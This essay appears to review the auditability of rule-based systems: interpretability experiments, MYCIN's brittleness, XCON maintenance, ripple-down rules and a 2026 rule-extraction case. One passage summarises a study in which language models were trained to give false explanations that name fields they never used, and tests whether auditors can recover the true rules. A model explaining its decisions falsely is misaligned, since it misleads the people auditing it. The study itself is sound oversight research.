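In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its errors. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum, so the results apply only indirectly to rules. Everyone saw the same predicted prices, but only some participants also saw the weights.

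As expected, people who saw a model with two weights were best at predicting its output. The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Unexpectedly, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

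Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. Two results fit this explanation. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own price for each apartment before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned only among participants who saw no warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

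The researchers themselves easily found the fault by looking at the weights. They saw that the model valued bathrooms too highly and designed the three-bathroom apartment around that. Readability probably helps much more when people are looking for a model's weak points than when they are using it to price one apartment after another. A clerk who approves invoices with the rules on the screen is using the rules rather than looking for their faults, and so shouldn't count as a safety check on them.

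Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, set a task much closer to auditing a guardrail. They asked 62 people whether written constraints would guarantee that a team of simulated agents won a game of capture the flag by fetching a flag and bringing it home without running into an opponent. Constraints were valid only if every plan that obeyed them won. If the constraints were not valid, participants had to say whether no plan could satisfy them or some permitted plan would lose. Each participant judged 30 cases, with the constraints written as logical formulas, indented English or decision trees.

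Participants judged the constraints correctly 45 percent of the time. Half of the constraints were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants leaned towards approval, and were usually right about valid constraints but wrong more than half the time about constraints that permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan the constraints allowed.

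Neither the format nor the complexity of the constraints had a significant effect on accuracy. The 13 participants who knew formal logic well tended to do better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Most participants were new to the task and stood to lose only a small bonus, so experienced safety engineers with more time would probably do better. Even so, accuracy was poor for constraints of only 17 to 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues also checked 25 papers that described such constraints as interpretable, and none had tested the claim with human readers.

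### When the description is wrong

Participants in these experiments read an accurate description of the system, whereas extracted rules are usually approximate. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such inaccuracy affects readers. They showed 200 people curves and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each one. The classification depended on whether a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a coloured overlay was meant to mark that stretch. Each participant saw overlays that covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of it.

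The average scores were 69, 62.5, 54 and 52.5 percent, where guessing would give 50. The difference in scores between overlays that were 100 and 85 percent correct could be due to chance, but at 70 percent correct the explanations had lost most of their value. Even with fully correct overlays, only 14 of 51 people could say afterwards what the AI was detecting. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their scores only when the overlays were fully correct, so the ratings would do little to help detect a bad explanation. The explanations were highlighted curves rather than rules, and a wrong rule may be easier or harder to spot.

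Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, studied the earlier step of recovering the rule from a model. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden decision trees, so they knew the correct rule for each model. Each tree used between one and four of the ten fields in every input. The scenarios included buying a car, choosing a film, and deciding whether to violate a safety policy, where the fields included the level of oversight and whether logging was on.

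A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and another third learned only to make the decisions. The rest learned false explanations that named fields the tree never used. For example, a model might base its decision on whether logging was off but cite tool access in its explanation.

The auditor was also a language model. It received ten of the audited model's decisions, sometimes with one further source of information, and wrote its guess at the rule that model followed. Another language model then applied the rule to 90 other cases. The table gives the rule's fidelity, which is the share of those cases in which it matched the audited model's decision.

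| What the auditor received | Model gives no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching uses the model's internal calculations to estimate how much each field contributed to a decision. It and a simpler related method were the only internal tools that reliably helped. Results from the others mostly reflected which field was being examined and barely reflected whether it affected the decision. Truthful explanations helped more than any internal tool, but an auditor can't count on that benefit without knowing whether the explanations are truthful. False explanations were just as readable, and they led the auditor to name irrelevant fields more often than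 chance.

Larger trees were much harder to recover. When the models gave no explanations, the auditor with relevance patching scored 97 percent on trees that used one field and 61 percent on trees that used four. A tree with four fields has only 15 tests, far fewer than many of the trees distilled from control policies. The main obstacle was probably having so few examples. A simple program that searched for trees consistent with the same ten decisions scored 58 percent on the largest trees, and every method improved with more examples. Trepan uses thousands of queries at each node. *Pando* therefore gives reason to distrust quick audits, but it doesn't show that extraction fails when an auditor can query the model freely.

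### Why counting rules is not enough

The number of rules and conditions roughly measures how much there is to read, but a short list can still be very hard to audit.

A rule that is easy to read can still be hard to check if it contains a vague predicate. The rule that blocks destructive file operations unless the file is temporary is one line of plain English. But if the code that identifies temporary files accepts anything in a folder called "tmp", the agent can delete the only copy of a database saved there. A reviewer therefore has to audit that code as well, and if a neural network makes the decision, the reviewer again has to work out what a neural network is doing. Lage and colleagues' participants found new concepts the most time-consuming part of a rule set, even with exact definitions in front of them.

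Rules can also be harmless separately and dangerous together. Suppose the invoice company uses these three rules, and the program stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is under $1,000, approve.
2. If the bank details changed in the past 30 days, refuse.
3. Otherwise, send the invoice to a manager.

The company pays every small invoice from an approved supplier, even soon after a change of bank details, because the first rule applies before the second. Someone who reads only the second rule will conclude that the company never pays an invoice soon after such a change. Swapping the two rules removes the fault without changing the number of rules or conditions.

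Ordered lists seem to be harder to read. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) surveyed 70 undergraduates, who were least accurate with a method that joins its rules with "else if". The paper suggests that the ordering may be the reason. Unordered rules avoid that problem only if no two of them conflict. A set of 20 rules contains 190 pairs to check, and some conflicts involve three or more rules.

A better test of auditability would be to plant known faults in a set of rules, then count the faults a reviewer finds and the sound rules the reviewer rejects. Siu and colleagues suggest two changes that might improve the results. Reviewers could be asked which of several sets of constraints is valid, so that they can't simply approve the one in front of them, and they could be shown examples of what the constraints allow. A computer can generate such examples even from a list as long as Lal and Mithal's,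 and a reviewer could judge them one at a time.

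## Why did expert systems fail on cases their builders had not foreseen?

Builders of expert systems tested their rules on the kinds of case they had in mind, and the programs often did well on them. On a case just outside that range, a program could give bad advice without any sign that something was unusual. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations.

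His example is Stanford's MYCIN, which covered blood infections and meningitis. If a doctor enters that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of untreated diarrhoea long before that. MYCIN's one defence against unfamiliar cases was to reject the name of any bacterium it had no entry for, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, as an "unrecognized response". It couldn't detect when a bacterium it did have an entry for appeared in a situation that its rules didn't cover.

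### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN works backwards from a question, such as which organisms are causing an infection. It finds every rule that could help answer the question, then treats each condition in those rules as a new question, until it reaches something it has to ask the doctor. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives an example of such a rule. If the infection is bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*. The numbers combine the strength of the evidence with how important it is to consider that organism when choosing a treatment.

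In one consultation, a MYCIN rule depended on whether the patient had received corticosteroids, but the program prompted the doctor to say whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor said no. One rule then concluded that the patient was not immunosuppressed, and another that the patient had definitely not received corticosteroids, so the steroid rule did not apply. That inference is sound only if the doctor considered steroids when answering the more general question. A doctor who overlooked them would get advice that wrongly treated their absence as certain.

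Another rule links alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis, but only in patients over 17. Clancey explains that the rule's builders added the age condition because they assumed that younger patients are not alcoholics. The rule therefore does not cover a 16-year-old who drinks heavily, although its medical rationale would apply equally to that patient.

MYCIN's broadest assumption is in its instructions, which *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces: "It is understood that you have a patient who may have an infection." McCarthy points out that MYCIN's rules cannot represent doctors, hospitals, illness or death. The user therefore has to supply everything that depends on them.

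### What the evaluations measured

MYCIN did very well in formal tests. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared its drug recommendations for ten difficult meningitis cases with those of seven Stanford doctors, a medical student and the doctors who had originally treated the patients. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing that one set came from a computer. They found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the five Stanford faculty members. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered every treatable organism.

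*The Problem of Evaluation* describes two earlier studies in which the system received approval ratings of about 75 percent. Its builders found these ratings disappointing until the blinded study showed that experts' own prescriptions rarely receive that much approval from other experts.

These figures provide almost no evidence about how brittle MYCIN was. The physician who chose the ten cases picked patients already known to have meningitis, so the test could not include anyone with a different disease. MYCIN was also never used routinely, so there is no record of how often it would have met such patients.

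Programs with a wider scope got more mixed results. INTERNIST-I covered more than 500 diseases. In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested it on 19 hard cases from a medical journal. It did about as well as the clinicians at the patients' hospital but worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print, and its builders judged it too unreliable for clinical use. In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested four commercial programs on 105 difficult cases, and the proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 percent. These studies don't measure brittleness directly either, because a difficult case may still have been foreseen.

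### Missing reasons

Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the rules left out most of what a student needed. One rule is not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection might kill the child and only tetracycline would help. MYCIN can't make that exception because its rule includes only the age and the drug, not the reason for the restriction.

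MYCIN's builders deliberately left out intermediate steps that would not improve the advice or make it clearer to doctors, according to *Additional Knowledge Structures*, a chapter from the project. The chapter acknowledges that these omissions make it hard to know "exactly how far the premise clause can be stretched safely".

The rules also left out strategy. MYCIN checks whether an infection is meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial because the rule's author wrote the conditions in that order. When Clancey's group reorganised the rules to make the strategy explicit, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the conditions were for.

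William Swartout made a similar argument in the early 1980s about a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. The program could describe what it did but not justify it, because the medical knowledge its programmers had relied on was not in the code. His solution was to generate the program automatically from medical facts and principles and record each step.

Recording the reasons for its rules would not always have been enough for an expert system to handle an unforeseen case. Clancey's best example is an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, an organism that people normally caught in the San Joaquin Valley. Freak winds had carried it to the Bay Area, so patients caught it without traveling. An expert who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of this, while a rule that relied on travel would have missed it. A program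 that stored the reason for the rule would still have needed someone to tell it about the winds.

The reasons behind a rule can also be unavailable or wrong. Clancey reports that doctors asked to justify rules they believed and followed often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research discredited that explanation, but the rule still works. Anyone who used the explanation to decide how far to extend the rule would be relying on a false theory.

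Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey had come to see a justification as a record of why the designers chose a rule, not as an objective account of why the rule is correct. He thought the record should include what had gone wrong with earlier versions. He also wrote that, if he could start again, he would challenge students to find new cases that MYCIN got wrong and explain why it failed. That seems a better test of a rule's limits than asking its author for a reason.

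### Missing common sense

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum blamed the brittleness of expert systems on a lack of common sense. The standard illustration is a system that is given a man's laboratory results and concludes that he is pregnant, because its builders never specified that only women become pregnant. Compton, Preston and colleagues (1996), in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, repeat this story but suggest it may be apocryphal. At least two well-known systems had guarded against this kind of error. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, and INTERNIST-I stored about 6,500 relations between findings, including the fact that men don't have menstrual problems.

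Nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter, although a single missing fact is easy to add once somebody has thought of it. Lenat tried to solve this problem with Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down enough everyday knowledge for specialised systems to fall back on. The project moved to a separate company, Cycorp, in the 1990s, and its staff eventually entered millions of statements by hand. Cyc had some commercial uses, but it never became the shared foundation for other expert systems that its founders had hoped for.

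That outcome doesn't refute the diagnosis, because common sense might be what was missing and still be too much work to write down. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, had already advised developers to avoid tasks that depend heavily on common sense, which they called a "tar pit". The cholera case fits the diagnosis well, since any adult knows that a treatment is useless if the patient dies before it works. But Compton and colleagues point out that expert systems also make stupid errors within their own speciality. Everyday knowledge would not enable a program to interpret an odd combination of thyroid hormone levels.

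### Rules as answers to particular cases

Paul Compton and Bob Jansen maintained Garvan-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests for a Sydney laboratory. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) summarises the view they formed from that work, which is that experts never explain how they reached a conclusion. They justify it as correct, and the justification suits the context in which someone asked for it. An expert who says "this patient has an underactive thyroid because the TSH is high" (TSH is a hormone that controls the thyroid) is distinguishing this patient from others the listener might have in mind. If that sentence is written down as a general rule, it also applies to patients the expert wasn't thinking about.

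This would explain why Clancey's doctors struggled to justify their rules. If they had never reasoned through the intermediate steps, the interviewer could not recover those steps by asking more questions. This also implies that more interviewing before a system goes into use has limited value. Compton and colleagues say that experts' answers become "rather speculative" when the data are outside their experience. They preferred to add rules as errors came up in use and to keep the case that prompted each rule, an approach known as ripple-down rules.

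The two accounts are partly compatible. The reason for the tetracycline rule is real and useful, even if no doctor works through it when prescribing. Compton and Jansen's account seems more convincing for the many rules that rest on experience alone, and it led to something that could be measured.

### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

Compton and colleagues wanted a program to give a warning whenever a case differed from those it had already processed. For each path through the rules, the program stores the values of every attribute in the cases that have followed that path. For numbers, it stores only the lowest and highest. If a new case has any value outside this record, the program flags its conclusion for an expert to check. If the expert agrees, the program adds the new value to the record. Otherwise the expert writes a new rule, whose record starts with that case.

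Suppose an invoice program approves any invoice from a known supplier that matches a purchase order. So far, the invoices it has approved have been for amounts between $40 and $2,300, always with unchanged bank details. The program would give a warning for a $5,000 invoice, and for a $500 invoice with new bank details, even though its rule doesn't mention bank details. But after an expert has accepted the $500 invoice, a $2,300 invoice with new bank details would get no warning, because the program compares each value with past cases separately and doesn't check combinations.

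The main test used 21,822 sets of thyroid results with 60 possible interpretations. The program began with no rules and gained one whenever it made an error. In a second version, it gained a rule after an error only if it had also given a warning. The table includes two smaller tests on board games.

| Data | Errors with no warning | Undetected errors, share of all cases | False warnings, share of all cases |
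|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid, all errors corrected | 8% | 0.2% | about 15% |
| Thyroid, only flagged errors corrected | 14% | 0.4% | about 15% |
| Chess endgames | 19% | 0.3% | 7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 28% | 1.5% | 14% |

In the second thyroid test, the program was wrong in only 2.8 percent of cases, so about six out of seven warnings were false. Checking the warnings was still much less work than checking every case. In an earlier study, a human expert built 600 rules by hand. The warnings caught every error, but about 40 percent of cases produced a false warning. The expert said that most of these were easy to dismiss. For instance, a warning about a record high TSH can be dismissed because such a value only makes an underactive thyroid more likely. Compton and colleagues proposed a second set of rules to cancel such warnings but had not tested it.

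Nearly all of the 47 errors missed in the first thyroid test involved several results that were each only slightly abnormal. Several such results together can change the diagnosis, even though one alone means little. Recording pairs of values would catch more of these errors but also produce more false warnings. The thyroid data has 32 attributes, so each path would need 496 tables, one for each pair. Tic-tac-toe would need combinations of three, since a square matters only in relation to the others in its line.

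Missed errors rose from 8 to 52 percent when the program kept one record for each conclusion instead of one for each path. A value that is normal on one path to a diagnosis can be very unusual on another, and pooling the paths hides this. The result fits Compton and Jansen's view that a rule holds only in its context.

The test was easier than real use. The "expert" was another set of rules, which a learning program had derived from similar data, and the correct answers came from Garvan-ES1, so nobody checked them against what happened to the patients. The researchers also chose cases from a period when the mix appeared stable, and then shuffled them. The figures therefore measure how well the warnings work while a program is still learning a fixed range of cases, not how well they work when a new disease or laboratory method arrives.

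### Rules with no expert behind them

Clancey's explanation applies even more strongly to rules extracted from a network. These rules also link conditions to a conclusion without giving the reasoning, and they have no human author to question for hours about it. An auditor can run the network on any invented case, but will get only an output, not a reason, and the output may be little better than a guess if the training data included no similar case. Someone has to work out the reason from outside knowledge, as the doctors did with the asthma rule.

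Extracted rules also lack common sense, because they can use only the properties that someone chose to describe each case. Distilling an agent built on a language model could therefore produce rules that are more brittle than the agent itself. The model may well encode the fact that cholera patients need fluids, but rules about the order of the agent's tool calls will not preserve it.

Extracted rules also depend on the cases used to produce them, although Compton and Jansen's account of experts doesn't apply literally to a network, which doesn't justify its conclusions to a colleague. Simplified copies of networks can go wrong when the cases change. Unlike the cases behind an expert's rules, however, these cases are usually on file. Each leaf of a distilled tree could store the range of every input among the examples that reached it, including inputs that the tree never tests. This method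 suits trees, where each case follows a single path, better than rules that chain through hidden units, where several routes can lead to the same intermediate conclusion. Pooling routes made the thyroid warnings miss half the errors.

The warning is useful only if someone competent responds to it. In Compton's method, an expert decides whether the conclusion is right and writes a new rule if it isn't. Sending the case back to the network would save the expert's time, but the network was trained on much the same cases used to produce the rules and may be just as likely to be wrong.

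## What did it take to keep large rule bases correct?

A rule base goes out of date even if every rule in it was right at first, because products, procedures and customers change. The best-known record of the upkeep this requires comes from XCON, the expert system that configured computer orders for Digital Equipment. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen devised a method called ripple-down rules for their thyroid program in an attempt to make such upkeep much easier.

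### XCON at Digital

Digital let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. For each order, someone had to work out which parts were missing, where every part would go and which cables would connect them. Digital tried several times to write a conventional program for this and failed. In December 1978 it turned to John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University, as McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981).

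The first version of XCON had about 250 rules, took three person-months to write and could configure simple orders. Five months later it had 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that special situations needed twice as many rules as the basic task. He discovered these situations by showing the program's output to experts. When they found a mistake, they usually remembered several related exceptions. The experts had sworn that they had already told him everything about two parts of the task, but they had left things out.

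In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's configurations for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that Digital's human configurers didn't normally work out. The company put XCON into regular use in January 1980, expecting it to get at least 90 percent of orders right before long. But between May and December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The causes were spread fairly evenly over five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component descriptions, errors in the order data, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. The first three are faults in the system itself, so roughly 24 percent of orders had a real fault. The experts had found mistakes at about the same rate, so the company had little evidence for expecting 90 percent.

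Correcting faults accounted for only part of the program's growth. McDermott's group rewrote XCON in the first half of 1980, cutting it to about 500 rules, but by December it had 850. About 100 of the 350 new rules supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. Another 100 planned the layout of the customer's computer room, and 100 more handled special requirements from customers who ordered many nearly identical machines. The remaining 50 were added because the factories didn't want XCON to add missing parts to incomplete orders, although that had been one of the main reasons for building it. They preferred to assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest.

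The rewrite took four person-months. The team eliminated about 150 rules by merging duplicates, finding more general rules and simplifying how the program worked. McDermott concluded that a rule base like this has to grow piece by piece, since experts recall many exceptions only when they see a mistake. But growing that way makes it convoluted, and he expected XCON to need rewriting again.

KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history, puts XCON at about 3,300 rules and 5,500 component descriptions by November 1983. After seven years it had 6,200 rules, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). About half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 per working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. Wright (1993), describing a later configuration system at AT&T, considered XCON's most serious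 drawback to be the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid.

Digital probably found the effort worthwhile. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a university teaching page, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and that it was thought to save $25 million a year. If these second-hand figures are right, XCON still got between 1,600 and 4,000 of those orders wrong.

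### How rules interfere with each other

XCON kept the facts about the current order in a shared working memory. In each cycle, the program found every rule whose conditions matched those facts, chose one and carried out its action. The action changed the facts, so different rules might match in the next cycle. A typical order took about 1,000 steps. One rule affected another only by changing the shared facts, so a maintainer couldn't tell from a rule's text which other rules depended on it.

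When several rules matched, it often made no difference which one went first. Where it did, XCON relied heavily on a convention that special cases come first: if one rule used all the facts that another used and at least one more, the program chose the rule that used more. Here is a simplified example:

1. If a circuit board is waiting and a slot is free, put the board in the slot.
2. If a circuit board is waiting, a slot is free and the board needs space on a panel, check the panel.

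Whenever both rules match, the program chooses rule 2, although neither rule mentions the other. Suppose a maintainer makes rule 1 stricter by requiring that the electrical load on the slot be known. Rule 1 now uses a fact that rule 2 doesn't, so rule 2 no longer counts as a special case of rule 1. The edit to rule 1 has therefore changed the effect of rule 2, because the program has to choose between them in some other way and may install the board before anyone has checked the panel.

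McDermott limited such interference by grouping the rules by subtask. Within a group, rule writers could assume certain things about the state of the order and leave them out of a rule's conditions. This kept the conditions short but left the assumptions unstated. Among 850 rules there are about 360,000 pairs that could conflict, and among 6,200 there are about 19 million. Very few pairs interact, but a maintainer needs to know which ones do.

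Digital responded with a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit" (R1 was XCON's original name). Developers using RIME stated which part of the task a rule belonged to and what job it did there, such as proposing a next step, ruling one out or carrying one out. They also wrote down the order of these jobs, which had previously depended on how the conditions of different rules happened to overlap. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME while Digital was still writing XCON's successor in it, so their paper discusses its potential without years of experience to draw on.

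Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, similarly argued that rules in large expert systems were hard to understand and change because developers usually hadn't specified what each rule was for. The paper's system separated a rule's purpose from the details of carrying it out, and let developers state how the program should choose between alternatives. Redesigns like these can make each change safer and quicker, but they don't reduce the number of changes, which for XCON depended mostly on how often Digital altered its products.

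### Corrections as exceptions

Compton and Jansen's thyroid program, Garvan-ES1, had been in routine use since 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. It had grown to about 650 rules and become difficult to maintain. With ripple-down rules, the expert makes every correction by attaching an exception to the rule that gave the wrong conclusion, and never edits an existing rule.

In *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, Gaines and Compton give an example from the rebuilt thyroid program. One rule gives diagnosis 32 if two measures of thyroid hormone are low. An exception to that rule, written for case 25, gives diagnosis 11 instead if TSH is high.

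1. Case 41 arrives. Both hormone measures are low and TSH is high, so the program gives diagnosis 11. The expert decides that it should be 15.
2. The program shows case 41 beside case 25, the only case diagnosed by that exception so far, and marks the differences. For instance, the patient in case 41 is recorded as sick and the one in case 25 is not.
3. The expert chooses one or more differences that justify the new diagnosis, in this case the sickness.
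4. The program attaches a new exception to the old one: if the patient is sick, the diagnosis is 15. It stores case 41 with this rule.
5. Case 25 still gets diagnosis 11, because the new condition is false for that patient.

An expert can also attach an alternative to a rule, which the program tries only when that rule doesn't apply. Case 79 had no TSH result, so the exception for high TSH didn't apply and the program fell back on diagnosis 32. That was wrong too, so the expert attached an alternative to the exception.

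Exactly one rule decides each case, so a new rule can change only conclusions that one existing rule would otherwise have given. The expert therefore has to compare the new case only with the cases stored for that rule, however large the rule base becomes. The rebuilt Garvan-ES1 had about 550 rules, simpler than the original ones, and experts could add ten rules an hour, up from about two a day. This comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because the people rebuilding the program already had a working version and thousands of its cases.

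The guarantee covers only the stored cases. If a later patient is sick but should still get diagnosis 11, the program will now give 15, and it will repeat the error for similar patients until someone notices. The expert's choice of conditions therefore matters a lot, and experts seem to have chosen as few as possible. The hand-built thyroid rules averaged 1.3 conditions each.

### Ripple-down rules in hospital laboratories

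PEIRS was the first system to use the method in routine practice from the start. It wrote comments on test results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a doctor training in chemical pathology built about 2,000 rules for it, all but 200 of them after it went into use. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS commented on about 100, which a pathologist then checked.

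People who had worked on PEIRS founded Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the method to other laboratories. In 2006, Compton and three colleagues reported that one customer had added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while interpreting 6,000,000 cases, or about one rule for every 375 cases. At the median time of a minute or two per rule, this would have taken between 9 and 18 hours a month. In another laboratory, a rule base that reached 3,000 rules over eight years took about 28 hours of rule writing in the first year and about ten or fewer in each later year. Some of these figures come from the company, in which Compton owns a small share, but the continued use of the software supports them.

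Laboratory comments suit the method better than XCON's task did. A pathologist can judge one comment from one report, whereas each of XCON's 1,000 steps changed the situation for the next one. The hours also cover only writing rules, not the time pathologists spend reading reports and noticing errors.

Ripple-down rules have other drawbacks. An exception applies only beneath the rule it is attached to, so an expert may have to make the same correction in many places. If sickness changes the right diagnosis under 20 different rules, the expert may have to write 20 similar exceptions, each after a separate mistake. The procedure doesn't include a later rewrite to merge them, like the one McDermott's group did for XCON. An expert may also wrongly accept a conclusion, which leaves the faulty rule in place.

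Erudine, a company that has since closed, used the same procedure to imitate old business systems that its clients wanted to replace. An analyst received each system's cases and outputs and wrote ripple-down rules until the rules gave the same results. This was distillation by hand, and it also copied the old system's mistakes unless the analyst recognised them.

### Hand-built and automatically learned rules

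Gaines and Compton also tested whether a program could write ripple-down rules as well as an expert. Their program, Induct, begins with the most common diagnosis and looks for conditions that pick it out. Suppose a fraction *p* of all cases have that diagnosis, and a candidate rule selects *s* cases, of which *c* have it. The probability that *s* randomly chosen cases would include at least *c* correct ones is

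Σ C(s, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ˢ⁻ⁱ, for i from c to s,

where C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases from *s*. If 20 percent of cases have the diagnosis and a rule gets four out of five right, this probability is about 0.7 percent, so the rule is unlikely to be a fluke. Induct adds whichever condition makes the probability lowest and stops when a further improvement could easily be due to chance. It then repeats the procedure twice, once on the rule's mistakes to find exceptions and once on the cases the rule doesn't cover to find alternatives.

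The comparison used 9,514 thyroid cases, 8,000 to build the rules and 1,514 to test them. ID3 is an older program that learns decision trees.

| How the rules were made | Rules | Errors on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| By an expert | 550 | 2.8% |
| By ID3 | 502 | 2.71% |
| By Induct | 195 | 2.31% |

Induct needed about a third as many rules as the expert. It got only about seven more of the 1,514 test cases right, a difference that could be due to chance. Gaines and Compton point out that the expert wrote each rule in response to one mistake, while Induct had statistics on all the relevant cases. Unlike Induct, an expert can introduce a property that nobody had recorded before, and experts at St Vincent's did this regularly.

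Experts' rules may also stay more accurate than learned models when the cases change. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes an IBM project to clean up Indian street addresses. Ripple-down rules and two learned models did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the training data, but the rules did much better on addresses from all over India, presumably because the people who wrote them knew what an address should look like.

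Gaines and Compton then measured how quickly rules go out of date. They divided 43,472 thyroid cases from late 1979 to early 1990 into eight successive blocks and had Induct learn rules from each. The rules from the first block made errors in 4.3 percent of cases in the second block, 10.4 percent in the fourth and 14.1 percent in the fifth. The worst period was around 1984, when the hospital changed its procedures as the expert system came in. Rules learned from the fifth block made errors in only about 4 percent of cases in each of the last three blocks. When Induct relearned the rules after every 500 cases, using all the data up to that point, errors eventually fell below 2 percent. Relearning replaces the work of writing rules, but someone still has to supply the correct diagnosis for every new case.

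### A rule base from 2026

Language models can now draft and revise rules. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a rule base for a large Chinese delivery company whose auditors decide appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. Software recorded two auditors at work on 555 cases. One model turned most of the recordings into structured records, and another drafted rules from those records.

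The first draft of the rules worked no better than giving the models no rules, so the team revised it in eight rounds. In each round, they ran the rules on 10 to 20 new cases and sorted the errors by cause: a missing rule, a wrong rule or two conflicting rules. They then corrected each cause, which often accounted for several errors. This took about 70 hours of expert time and produced 62 rules.

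In round five, accuracy fell from 90 to 70 percent. Two rounds earlier, the team had added a rule to reject an appeal if the screen showed the code for shared liability. But the screen shows the current code, and the auditor might have just changed it while granting the appeal. No documentation mentioned this. The team rewrote the rule to rely on what the auditor had written, and accuracy returned to 90 percent. The original rule was faulty, but each round had so few cases that these swings represent only a handful of decisions.

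For daily use, the company ran a Python program based on these rules, which a person extended over 22 days of operation and 3,349 cases. The table compares this program with one that approves every appeal. Accuracy in the table means agreement with the human auditors.

| Test cases | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of approving everything | Share of auditors' rejections that the rules caught |
|---|---|---|---|
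| 993 used in development | 79.6% | 74.6% | 39% |
| 1,462 held out | 77.3% | 76.6% | 29% |
| 894 from a later week | 76.8% | 74.6% | 34% |

On the held-out cases, the program scored 0.7 percentage points higher than approving every case would have, a difference that could be due to chance. Its rules also missed 71 percent of the appeals that auditors rejected. Zha and colleagues emphasise that the program did better than the language model it replaced, which scored 72.7 percent on the development cases, but approving every case would also have beaten that model.

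The ranking also depended on the sample. On another 139 cases, the Python program scored 74.1 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.2 percent with the 62 rules in its instructions and 82.7 percent without them. On the 993 development cases, the same model without rules had scored only 43.8 percent. The results show that rules can be easy to inspect and run with little compute, but are weak evidence that these rules captured how the auditors decide.

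Zha and colleagues also automated the revisions. A run of eight rounds cost $5 to $10. With the resulting rules, Opus averaged 80.6 percent on the 139 cases, at least as high as its score with the hand-revised rules. Researchers have since applied this kind of automatic revision to guardrail rules.

### What maintenance requires

A rule base needs an owner with enough time and authority to change it. Digital set up a group of 12 people for XCON: a manager, three people who collected component data, five who maintained the rules and three who organised the flow of information between departments. The rule maintainers needed about three months to become proficient in the language. PEIRS needed only one trainee pathologist, but it went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't send cases to it. The owner therefore also has to maintain the rule base's connections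 to other systems.

Any change also needs testing on stored cases before release. At the delivery company, someone replaced the 62 rules with a simple tree of four rules without running this test. The tree averaged 67.5 percent accuracy across five language models on 40 held-out cases, compared with 75.1 percent for the original rules.

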